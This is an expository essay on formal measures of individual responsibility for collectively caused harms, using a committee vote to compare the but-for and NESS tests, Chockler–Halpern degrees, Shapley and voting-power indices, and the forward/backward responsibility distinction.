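# Individual Responsibility for Shared Outcomes: Measuring the Power to Prevent a Harm and the Contribution to It

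## Two questions about a harm that many people bring about

When several people bring about a harm together, it is often hard to say how responsible each of them is. This is true when a hospital board approves an unsafe treatment, or when millions of households and firms warm the climate. Writers in ethics, law, game theory and computer science have tried to define each participant's responsibility for such an outcome, and some have tried to quantify it. Their measures address two different questions: how far a person could have prevented the harm, and how far she contributed to it.

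### Five votes and the but-for test

Each of the five members of a committee votes for one of two proposals, and three votes are enough to pass a proposal. Proposal U would seriously harm people outside the committee, and proposal A is acceptable. The ballot is secret, so no member knows how the others are voting. U passes, which may be by 3 to 2, 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Whoever judges the members afterwards knows how each of them voted.

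The standard test of whether a member caused the harm is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. We apply it by changing one member's vote and leaving the other four as they were.

| Votes for U and A | If one U voter had switched | U voters who pass the but-for test | Fewest U voters who could have stopped U by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
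| 3–2 | A passes 3–2 | all three | 1 |
| 4–1 | U passes 3–2 | none | 2 |
| 5–0 | U passes 4–1 | none | 3 |

At 3 to 2, each U voter is pivotal, meaning that her vote decides the result given all the others, so each counts as a cause under the test. At 5 to 0, nobody counts as a cause. The more support the harm has, the fewer people count as having caused it. If one A voter had joined the three U voters at 3 to 2, none of the three would have counted as a cause.

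In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern get the same pattern from an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 6 to 5, everyone on the winning side is a cause of the result, but if it is 11 to 0, no one is. They allow that the second verdict may not seem so bad, since people do call the cause of a landslide "diffuse". The but-for test looks worse in their other example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so by that test her throw did not cause it to break.

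These are cases of overdetermination, in which more acts occurred than the outcome needed, so no single act passes the test. People in organisations can then excuse themselves by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out that this excuse is self-defeating, because it shifts responsibility to the people who would have acted instead, and each of them can say the same, which leaves no one responsible. Thompson therefore follows the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in amending the test so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome.

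The amendment fits two assassins who each fire a fatal shot. It fits a vote less well, because no single ballot is sufficient for the outcome. One has to remove some of the other U votes and keep the rest, and the NESS test is one way of doing that. It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

Thompson named the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state, Thompson (1980) argued, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem, in Thompson's view, because then all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson thinks that the search for responsible individuals can go much further than people usually assume,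 but after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the harm can exceed the total that one could fairly attribute to individuals. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later gave the phrase a narrower meaning. According to the review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they use it only for situations in which one can reasonably hold the collective responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals. The 5 to 0 vote is such a situation if the but-for test is the right test of individual responsibility, and many people would take that as a reason to doubt the test.

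### Before the vote and after it

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a case structured like the 4 to 1 vote. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. According to an influential theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, roughly, an agent is responsible only if the outcome would have changed with the agent's act while everyone else did what they actually did. By this test, none of the three is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and are inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest requiring only that the agent's act make a difference in at least one possible scenario. All three people meet this weaker condition, because each one's dose would have been decisive if one of the other two had poured nothing.

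They admit that the condition may be too weak, and the committee example shows how weak it is. Every U voter in a 5 to 0 vote meets it, but so does the lone A voter in a 4 to 1 vote, because her vote would have decided the outcome if the others had split two and two. The condition identifies a power that all five members had before the vote, so it does not distinguish those who used the power badly from the one who used it well.

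The two questions should be kept apart because a person can have the power to prevent a harm without contributing to it. Before the vote, nobody has contributed anything, and each of the five members has the same power to stop U. U then wins by 4 votes to 1. The member who voted for A had as much power to prevent the harm as each of the other four, but she did nothing to bring it about. Forward responsibility is the responsibility to help prevent a harm. It applies before the outcome is settled and depends on what a person or group can do. Backward responsibility applies after they have made their choices, and it is responsibility for what they contributed to the harm or to the risk of it.

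Van de Poel and Sand distinguish backward from forward questions by the standpoint of the person asking. Whether a minister would be to blame if a dam burst next year is a backward question, even if someone asks it today, because the person asking has to imagine that the dam has already burst. Whether the minister ought to have ordered an inspection last spring is a forward question, because answering it fairly requires taking the standpoint of a time when the dam still stood.

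They define forward responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something comes about, but they do not require that the agent be able to guarantee it. The director of a bus company is responsible for the passengers' safety because the director can ensure it under normal circumstances, even though no director can prevent every storm or terrorist attack. A single committee member voting in a secret ballot does not meet even this standard, because she can vote for A but cannot ensure that it passes. The formal measures require less. They measure the power to prevent a harm or make it less probable, and they treat that power as a matter of degree, so one voter among five can have some.

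### Other things that "responsibility" means

Hart told a story about a reckless ship's captain in which "responsible" referred in turn to the cause of the sinking, the captain's duties, his incompetence and his legal liability. Starting from stories like this one, the philosopher Nicole Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, separates six concepts, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) explains. All six can arise in a single committee. The chair may have a duty to circulate a safety study before the vote, which is a role responsibility. A member who cannot follow the argument lacks capacity responsibility. One who reads every paper and keeps every promise has virtue responsibility. Causal responsibility means only that one event caused another, as a storm causes a flood. We ascribe outcome responsibility when we hold someone responsible for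 the harm itself, and liability responsibility covers the penalty or compensation that may follow.

A person can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, describes eight-year-old Jane, who makes her own lunch and looks out for her brother John, who at seventeen skips school and leaves his mess to others. Jane is a responsible girl but not yet a fully responsible person, while John is a fully responsible person who behaves irresponsibly. Because John is capable of more, we may expect more of him, and so can blame him for more.

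The last step relies on how Vincent links the concepts. Capacity affects both what we can attribute to a person and which duties it makes sense to give them. Outcome responsibility requires both a causal link and a role, because any outcome has many causes and we need a reason to single one out. Liability depends on outcome responsibility, and the amount of liability also depends on the person's character. A measure of contribution therefore supplies the causal part of outcome responsibility.

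Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart class virtue and obligation as forward-looking senses of responsibility, and accountability, blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking ones. Accountability here means having to explain oneself, and van de Poel and Sand say that a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify demanding an explanation. If the committee announces only that U passed by 3 to 2, the injured parties can fairly ask all five members to account for themselves, though the two who voted against U will have a complete answer.

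### Trees, strategies and scenarios

Comparing measures requires a common way to record who could do what and what they knew. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) uses a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever someone makes a choice or something uncertain happens. Its tips are the possible outcomes. The whole committee's tree has 32 tips. A smaller tree is enough if three ballots are already on the table, two for U and one for A, and only members 4 and 5 still have to vote. U then passes if either of them votes for it.

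```
                      +-- U --> U passes 4-1   (harm)
       +-- U --> [5] -+
       |          :   +-- A --> U passes 3-2   (harm)
 [4] --+          :
       |          :   +-- U --> U passes 3-2   (harm)
       +-- A --> [5] -+
                      +-- A --> A passes 3-2
```

The drawing puts member 4 first, but the order does not matter because member 5 does not see what member 4 has done. The dotted line shows this by joining the two points that member 5 cannot tell apart, which together form an information set.

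A strategy is a plan that fixes what an agent does at every point where she may have to choose. Since member 5 must do the same thing throughout an information set, she has only two strategies, U and A. If she could see member 4's ballot, she would have four, including "copy member 4". A strategy can also cover successive choices. For example, a bystander who can rescue someone now, or hesitate and perhaps get a second chance, has the strategy "hesitate, then help if it is still possible", which we may well want to judge differently from helping at once. Groups have strategies too, and Heitzig and Hiller count any set of agents as a group, even if its members have never spoken to each other.

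A scenario is the counterpart of a strategy. It is one way that everyone outside the group might choose and that unknown facts might turn out. In the drawing, member 5 faces two scenarios. Her vote decides the outcome if member 4 votes for A, but makes no difference if member 4 votes for U. When all five members have yet to vote, each faces sixteen scenarios and is pivotal in the six where the other four split evenly.

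Turning six out of sixteen into a probability of 3/8 assumes that the others vote as if by tossing coins, and people dispute whether one may assume this or anything like it. Economists speak of risk when one can justify probabilities, and of ambiguity when one can only list the possibilities. Climate science has both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, made a statement of risk when it estimated that emitting no more than a further 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would give a 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. There is ambiguity when several climate models give different results and nobody can say how likely each is to be the right one.

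Heitzig and Hiller treat other people's choices as ambiguity. They argue that because agents have free will, a belief about what others will do cannot justify anyone's conduct, however sincerely the person holds it. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) add that such probabilities are extremely hard to assess objectively and that using them would allow unacceptable excuses. For example, a member who voted for U could plead that she was 95% sure it would pass anyway. But the rule also excludes beliefs based on good evidence, and Hiller and colleagues concede that people do reason about each other in probabilities. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern define blame as an average over the situations that the agent thought possible, weighted by how probable she thought each one was.

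### What a number is for

A yes-or-no test treats a voter in an 11 to 0 win either like a voter in a 6 to 5 win or like someone who had no part in the outcome. Chockler and Halpern want something in between, which requires a degree of responsibility, a number usually between 0 and 1.

Numbers also make it possible to compare voting rules. Braham and van Hees observe in *Voids or Fragmentation* that the same ballots can produce different outcomes under different rules, and so different responsibilities. Suppose the committee had required four votes for U instead of three. A 3 to 2 vote for U would then have done no harm. At 4 to 1, U would still have passed, but each of the four U voters would have met the but-for test, which none of them met under simple majority. A committee's designer may want to know this in advance. Hiller and colleagues, who are partly interested in autonomous machines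 that work together, would similarly use a measure to check, before a system runs, whether any bad outcome would leave no one responsible.

A measure that ranks people sensibly may still be useless for dividing costs, because the shares have to add up to the whole. People debating climate policy often set a country's backward responsibility equal to its past emissions, and those shares do add up. Heitzig and Hiller doubt that responsibility adds up this way. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, then on some views, including the legal theory of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as a lone gunman would be. The same problem arises when the committee votes 3 to 2. If passing the but-for test counts as a degree of 1, the three U voters have a total of 3, and billing each of them for the full damage would collect three times its cost.

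None of these numbers is enough to establish blame. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. In their example, Harry Truman was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible, one must also ask what else he could have done and what would have followed. Braham and van Hees hold a person morally responsible only if she could act autonomously, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life does not meet the last condition. Ignorance can also excuse a member who voted for U because someone had forged the safety study, even though he contributed as much to the harm as a member who had read the real study and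 did not care.

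## Forward responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

Before the committee votes, neither one member nor two together can be sure of stopping proposal U, since the remaining members are enough to pass it. Any three can stop U by voting for A. The strictest definition of forward responsibility requires such a guarantee. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, call a group forward responsible for a harm if it has a strategy that prevents the harm whatever everyone else does, and no smaller part of the group has one. In the committee, the forward responsible groups are exactly the ten groups of three. Four members can also stop U, but they are not a forward responsible group because any three of them would be enough.

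### What a group must be able to do

Bulling and Dastani had earlier based group responsibility on the power to preclude an outcome, in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*. They offered two versions. In the stronger one, a group that can prevent the harm is responsible only if every other group that can prevent it contains that group. No group on the committee meets this condition, since members 1, 2 and 3 can stop U without 4 and 5, and members 3, 4 and 5 can stop it without 1 and 2. The weaker version, which Baier and colleagues use, requires only that the group needs all its members to prevent the harm.

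The group must also know which strategy will work. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts only strategies that people can follow with the information they have. In an example from Baier and colleagues, ten marksmen form a firing squad and know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but not which one. The man with the live bullet could save the prisoner by holding his fire, but he does not know he has it, so only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner lives.

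Whether an agent has the power to prevent an outcome can also depend on how many steps a strategy may cover. In *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani describe a congress that must approve a war before the president can start it. They ask what each group can achieve in a single step, so the president lacks the power to prevent the war until congress has approved it. If a strategy may cover later steps, the president has that power from the beginning, because the president can plan not to start the war even if congress approves it. Allowing longer strategies seems to describe the president's power better, since nobody can start the war without the president.

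The strict definition requires the power to guarantee prevention, so it leaves out people who can only make an outcome less likely. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated health adviser that must choose among three treatments, with a 55%, 30% and 10% risk of death. No treatment rules out death, so under the strict definition the adviser has no responsibility to prevent it, even though its choice can change the patient's risk by up to 45 percentage points.

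### Dividing a group's power among its members

The strict definition gives a yes or a no for each group. To get a number for each person, Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) explains that economists designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it together. If people join a group one at a time, in random order, all the credit goes to the person whose arrival makes the group able to prevent the harm. A person's Shapley value is their probability of getting that credit.

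Write $v(G) = 1$ if group $G$ can prevent the harm and $v(G) = 0$ if it cannot. With $n$ people, the share of person $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{G \not\ni i} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every group $G$ that does not include $i$, and $|G|$ is the number of people in it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $G$ arrive before $i$. The bracket is 1 if $G$ can prevent the outcome with $i$ but not without $i$, and 0 otherwise.

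In the committee, a member makes the difference only by joining a group of two. The other four members form six such pairs, and the probability that a given pair arrives first, followed immediately by the member, is 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30. The member's share is 6/30, or 1/5, as expected when all five have equal votes.

The calculation is more useful when people's positions differ. In another example from Baier and colleagues, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. To save the prisoner, guard 3 must hold his fire and one of the other two must refuse to play his part, so the forward responsible groups are guards 1 and 3, and guards 2 and 3. The three guards can arrive in six orders. Guard 3 completes a group that can save the prisoner in the four orders in which he does not come first. In the other two, the second guard to arrive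 completes it, and guards 1 and 2 each do so once. Guard 3's share is therefore 2/3, and guards 1 and 2 have 1/6 each.

A simpler method divides 1 by the size of the smallest preventing group that a person belongs to. This gives each committee member 1/3. It also gives each of the three guards 1/2, even though guard 3 belongs to both groups. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) similarly objects that, under such a method, a part of a computer system that belongs to a single group of three scores higher than one that belongs to hundreds of groups of four.

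Yazdanpanah and Dastani use group size differently, to give partial responsibility to groups too small to prevent an outcome on their own. In their ten-seat congress, a bill needs six votes and each party votes as a bloc. The five Democrats can block the bill alone, and so can the three Republicans and two Greens together. The Republicans make up 3/5 of that second group and the Greens 2/5, so these are their degrees of responsibility. They argue that a campaigner with little money would do better to spend it on the Republicans. But the Republicans and Greens need each other equally to block the bill, and the Shapley value, with each party treated as one player, gives both 1/6.

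Yazdanpanah and colleagues favour the Shapley value for its fairness properties. If anyone can prevent the harm, the shares add up to 1. People with interchangeable positions get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. These properties are better suited to dividing a bill than to measuring power. Suppose U needed all five votes to pass. Each member could then stop it alone, and the other members' vetoes would not reduce that power. Yet each member's Shapley value would be only 1/5, because the shares must add up to 1 and the members are alike. For this reason, Baier and colleagues warn against comparing the values across different situations. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, go further and reject the fixed total as a requirement on measures of voting power.

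### The chance of being pivotal

People who studied constitutions wanted to know how much power a vote carries long before anyone applied these ideas to responsibility. The number of votes a person holds is a poor guide. In the original Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, three countries had four votes each, two had two, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed twelve votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly eleven in favour. They never could, because each had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's minister had no power to prevent anything by voting.

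Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that we measure a voter's power by the probability that she is pivotal if everyone else votes at random. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, arrived at the same measure in 1965. According to *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of these indices, Banzhaf's interest came from the American constitutional principle of "one person, one vote". A committee member is pivotal in six of her sixteen scenarios, so her Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 6/16, or 0.375. The five members' values add up to 1.875, which is no defect, because they are probabilities and not shares. Among $N$ voters under simple majority, the measure is approximately

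$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

With a million voters this is about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250. The Shapley value is only one in a million.

The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, is the Shapley value applied to voting. Abizadeh and Vetta describe how it can also be interpreted as a probability. All voters have the same probability of voting yes, which is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, rather than fixed at 1/2 as with fair coins. In the committee, the number of U votes among the other four members is then equally likely to be anything from zero to four. An even split is one of these five possibilities, so the chance of being pivotal is 1/5. The two indices disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how the other voters behave.

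Some theorists think the indices also measure different things. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover distinguishes power as influence over an outcome from power as a voter's expected share of some payoff. The payoff matters to a party bargaining over cabinet posts, but someone who wants to stop a harm to other people cares about influence. Using an index designed for dividing a payoff to measure that influence requires a separate argument.

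The sociologist James Coleman noticed that a single number also hides the difference between getting a proposal passed and stopping it. Coleman's "power to prevent action" covers only the ways of voting in which the proposal passes. It is the fraction of them in which the voter could have defeated the proposal by switching. For the committee under simple majority this is again 6/16. If U needs all five votes, each member's power to prevent it is 1, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls to 1/16, because four coin-tossing colleagues rarely all vote for U. Coleman's index suits forward responsibility better because it equals 1 exactly when a voter can prevent the proposal alone, so it agrees with the strict definition at that end of the scale. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) also find that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of the five conditions they think any measure should meet when some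 voters have a veto.

Abizadeh and Vetta's main criticism applies to all the classic indices. Like the but-for test, an index that counts only decisive votes implies that nobody exercised any power in a unanimous vote. They consider this a mistake because the voters produced the result together, so each had some effect on it. Their recursive measure gives partial credit. If a voter on the winning side is not pivotal, we imagine each winning voter switching in turn, keep the cases in which the result would have been the same, and find how often the first voter would then have been pivotal. If necessary, we repeat the step. When three people vote 3 to 0, there are three such cases and each voter is pivotal in two of them, so each gets 2/3.

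In the committee, the same procedure gives each U voter a measure of 1 after a 3 to 2 vote, 3/4 after 4 to 1 and 3/5 after 5 to 0. A member's recursive measure averages 0.6 over all 32 ways of voting. With $N$ voters under simple majority, the average is $(N+1)/2N$, so it never falls below one half. If the others vote at random, a voter among a million has one chance in 1,250 of changing the result, but her measured power is about 0.5.

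In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh defends the measure partly because it shows that members of a permanent minority have less voting power than others even if every vote has the same formal weight. That may be a good reason to use it in assessing how democratic a constitution is. But it is a poor measure of the power to prevent a harm, because in a large electorate it mostly counts participation in results that the voter could not have changed. The criticism of decisiveness is much stronger when decisiveness is used to measure what somebody contributed.

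### From power to duty

All of these numbers measure what people can do, which does not determine what they ought to do. In an example from Bulling and Dastani, two drivers will crash if both drive, and a relative of the second driver could prevent the crash by poisoning him so that he cannot drive. Each of the three can prevent the crash alone, so on the formal definition the relative is as responsible for it as either driver. Bulling and Dastani call their notion "free of any moral connotation" and add that poisoning should not be a serious alternative. The power to prevent a harm can create a duty only if there is an acceptable way to use it and the burden on the person is reasonable. A vote for A normally meets both conditions.

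It is harder to say what follows from a power that only a group has. Any three committee members can stop U, but under a secret ballot none of them can count on the other two. Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, notes a similar unease in world politics, where people claim moral responsibilities on behalf of temporary, self-selected collections of states. Most plausibly, the group's power gives each member a duty to do her part. For a committee member, this means voting for A and, if the rules allow it, talking to her colleagues beforehand. She cannot escape the duty by staying away, a manoeuvre that Bulling and Dastani mention, because she has the power when she decides whether to attend.

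According to the expected-value argument for voting, a person in a large electorate can have a significant duty to vote despite a tiny chance of being decisive, because one vote could prevent a very large harm. Suppose that about a million people vote on a proposal that would cost a million residents $100 each, or $100 million in total. If the others vote at random, one more vote against the proposal has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of defeating it, so on average that vote prevents $80,000 of harm. Few people can do as much good in an hour any other way. Under this model, the expected benefit even grows with the size of the electorate if the number of people at risk grows too. When both are four times as large, the chance of being decisive halves but the total harm at stake quadruples, so the expected benefit doubles.

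The weak point is the assumption that people vote at random. If a million people voted by coin toss, the margin would almost always be less than 0.3 percentage points, but real votes are seldom that close. The next table keeps the stakes fixed and changes only the assumption about the other voters.

| How the others vote | Chance of being decisive | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1 in 1,250 | $80,000 |
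| Each has a 51% chance of supporting the proposal | about 1 in 10^90 | practically nothing |
| All have the same chance of supporting it, unknown but between 45% and 55% | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 |
| All have the same chance of supporting it, unknown and between 0% and 100% | 1 in a million | $100 |

A change of one percentage point in the second row defeats the argument, but that row is no more realistic than the first. It assumes the voter knows her fellow citizens' leanings exactly, which she cannot learn from any poll. The third row is closer to the position of someone who has read the polls before a close vote. On those figures the argument still holds, though the benefit is far smaller than $80,000. The last row uses the Shapley–Shubik assumption. If the polls show the proposal ahead by twenty points, her chance of deciding the vote may be so small that even very large stakes would not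 give her much of a reason.

Defenders of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure can reply that its purpose is to assess voting rules apart from voters' preferences, not to predict elections. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts a dispute in which Braham and Holler argued that power is a property of the rules of a game and that its measurement must leave out the players' preferences. This defence is good for comparing seats on a council, but it does not help a citizen who wants to know whether her vote is likely to matter in the next election, because she needs the best available evidence about how the others will vote. Heitzig and Hiller, who exclude probabilities about other people's choices, would have her consider instead the scenario in which her vote has the most influence.

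The voter may also be wrong about which proposal is harmful. Suppose she is 60% confident in her judgement, and that if she is mistaken, defeating the proposal would do as much damage as she hoped to prevent. The $1,000 in the third row then falls to $200. Studying the proposals is therefore part of her duty, and possibly the larger part.

Even a large expected benefit gives a voter only a reason to vote. Whether she also has a duty to vote depends on how much we may ask of people for the sake of others, and moral theories differ widely on that. A committee member's position is simpler because she has accepted a role that includes a duty to read the safety study and vote on its merits. She would have that duty even if her chance of being decisive were much smaller than 0.375.

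That chance can also be zero. Suppose three members have openly cast irrevocable votes for U and the last two have yet to vote. The last two can no longer prevent U, so they have no forward responsibility to stop it, and a vote for A would prevent no expected harm. Many people would still think it wrong of them to vote for U. If it is wrong, the reason must be what they would be joining.

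## Backward responsibility as causal contribution

Suppose the last two members do vote for U after the other three, and it passes by 5 to 0. By the but-for test, no one contributed to the harm. Several measures are intended to improve on this test. Some are based on whether a vote belonged to a set of votes that was enough to pass U, and others on what else would have had to change before the vote mattered.

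### The NESS test

Hart and Honoré first stated the NESS test, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Fumerton and Kress write in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that most scholars regard Wright's version as an improvement. Under the test, a committee member's vote is a cause of U's passing if it belongs to a set of votes, all actually cast, that was enough to pass U but would not have been enough without that vote. "Enough" means that U would have passed however everyone outside the set had voted.

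At 5 to 0, the votes of members 1, 2 and 4 were enough to pass U, but those of members 1 and 2 alone were not. So member 4 is a cause, even though the outcome was already settled when she voted. By the same reasoning, so is every other member. At 4 to 1, all four U voters are causes. At 3 to 2, the only set of three U votes includes all three U voters, so each of them is a cause. Members who voted for A are never causes, because if a set of votes is enough to pass U, it is still enough after an A vote is removed.

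With unequal votes, someone can support the winning side without being a cause of the outcome. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes a committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. If only the first three vote in favour, the first two have enough votes without the third, with 55. The third member's 15 votes would not bring either of the other two to 51 alone, so she is not a cause of the proposal's passing.

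*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) applies this idea of contribution to software agents that plan their actions. It distinguishes contribution from active responsibility, which is bringing an outcome about, and from passive responsibility, which is letting it happen when one could have avoided it given what everyone else did. In a 5 to 0 vote, no member is responsible in either sense, but all five are contributors.

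### How far a vote was from being decisive

Distinguishing a U voter at 5 to 0 from one at 3 to 2 requires a degree of responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern built theirs on a definition of actual causation by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it in some variation of the case, for example if a few other people had voted differently. Chockler and Halpern then ask how large the variation has to be. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive, its degree of responsibility is

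$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that is not a cause gets 0. At 3 to 2, each U vote is already decisive, so $k=0$ and the degree is 1. At 4 to 1, one other U voter has to switch first, which gives 1/2. At 5 to 0, two have to switch, which gives 1/3. In their own example of eleven voters, everyone on the winning side of a 6 to 5 vote has degree 1. After an 11 to 0 vote everyone has 1/6, because five others must change their votes before a sixth can tip the result. After 1,001 to 0, the degree is 1/501.

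The number measures how much slack there was in the result. Chockler and Halpern apply it to the reliability of computer systems, where if a part has degree 1/3, the system could still do that part's job after any two failures. Similarly, with a vote of 5 to 0, U would have survived the loss of any two votes. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The name matters because slack is only one of the things we might want to know about a contribution. Chockler and Halpern point out that someone who decides an issue alone, by 1 vote to 0, gets the same degree as each winner of a 100 to 99 vote, although a winner of the larger vote may well feel that ninety-nine other people share the responsibility.

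They also worry about contributions of different sizes. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999 pounds, collapses. They assign each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting each act by its size so that the first person gets more. The 1/2 is a mistake, because the porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so by their own rule both have degree 1. Weighting does not change this, since the weights apply only when some other act has to change first. Their figures fit a porch that can bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough, both people would have degree 1/2, and the weighting would turn this into 9/10 and 1/10.

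Like the method that divides 1 by the size of the smallest preventing group, the degree depends only on the shortest route to being decisive, however many routes there were. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, acknowledges that the definition is naive and suggests some variants. One halves the degree with every change required, which would give the committee 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Another counts the routes. Suppose one person controls eight votes and another three, both support the winner, and each may split their votes. The second person becomes decisive if the first gives the winner three, four or five votes instead of eight. Those are three of the eight possible changes, so the second person's degree is 3/8. Under the original rule it is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the second person had one vote and the first had a thousand.

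Halpern did not explore what the counting variant implies. On the committee, it fails to distinguish a 4 to 1 result from a 5 to 0 result, which the degree was meant to do. In both cases, the other four members could have voted in fifteen other ways, and a U voter would have been decisive in six of them, so the variant gives 6/15. This is close to the 6/16 that measured a member's power before the vote, because the variant counts everything the others might have done.

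### Shares of the sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees also count routes, but only among the votes that people actually cast. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) note in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that they are one of several groups of philosophers who treat causal contribution as a matter of degree. Braham and van Hees accept that, for any single set of sufficient conditions, the NESS test either counts an act as a cause or does not. They argue that the degree of contribution comes from the number of such sets in which the act was necessary.

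Let $C_i$ be the collection of sets of actual votes that were enough to pass U and would not have been enough without the vote of member $i$. Her causal contribution is her share of all such cases:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\#C_i}{\sum_j \#C_j}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of sets in". At 5 to 0, member 1's vote is necessary in any set that contains exactly two other U votes. There are six such sets, the same goes for the other four members, and each gets 6/30, or 1/5. At 4 to 1 there are three ways to choose the two other U votes, or six sets if we also count those that include the idle A vote. Either way, each U voter gets 1/4. At 3 to 2, each gets 1/3.

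The sets may contain idle votes because Braham and van Hees use what they call the weak NESS test, in which only the act under examination must be necessary. The usual, strong version requires every element of the set to be necessary. Both versions identify the same causes on the committee, but the strong one can badly distort the shares. In their example, a proposal passes if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of members 2 to 5 do, and all five vote for it. Member 1 belongs to only one set without idle votes, which contains just her vote, while each of the others belongs to three. The strong version therefore gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, even though her vote is enough to pass the proposal by itself and each of theirs needs two more. With idle votes allowed, member 1's vote is necessary in eleven sets, so her share is 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

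Counting people can also mislead when one of them performs several acts. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would have killed the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 buys firm 3 and keeps dumping both toxins, counting by firm gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although nothing in the river has changed. Braham and van Hees therefore calculate a share for each act and add up each firm's shares, which gives 2/3 to firm 1 and 1/3 to firm 2.

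They treat quantities of a single substance in the same way, by dividing them into equal units. If one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin and another half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish, there are five half-litre units and the shares are 4/5 and 1/5. The second firm could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by stopping, yet it gets a fifth. For the garbage on the porch, this method gives the 9/10 and 1/10 that Chockler and Halpern were looking for.

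But the units are all alike, so they get equal shares, and each firm's responsibility is just its fraction of the total, regardless of how much was needed to do the damage. Wright discussed a case in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough to cause an injury. The first defendant's discharge was both necessary and sufficient for the injury, and the second's was neither. Dividing the discharges into units gives the defendants 15/28 and 13/28, about half each. For Halpern, whether the second defendant is a cause depends on what the first could have done. If the first could only have released all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. If the first could have released any amount, the second is a cause, because his 13 units would have been decisive had the first released, say, 4. Halpern's approach seems better, since dividing a discharge into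 units assumes that somebody could have released it in parts.

### Groups that could have changed the result

Baier and colleagues keep the but-for test and apply it to groups as well as individuals. A group is causally backward responsible for a harm if it could have avoided the harm by using another strategy, with everyone else's strategies and all chance events held fixed, and no smaller part of the group could have done so. They then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals, as they do for forward responsibility.

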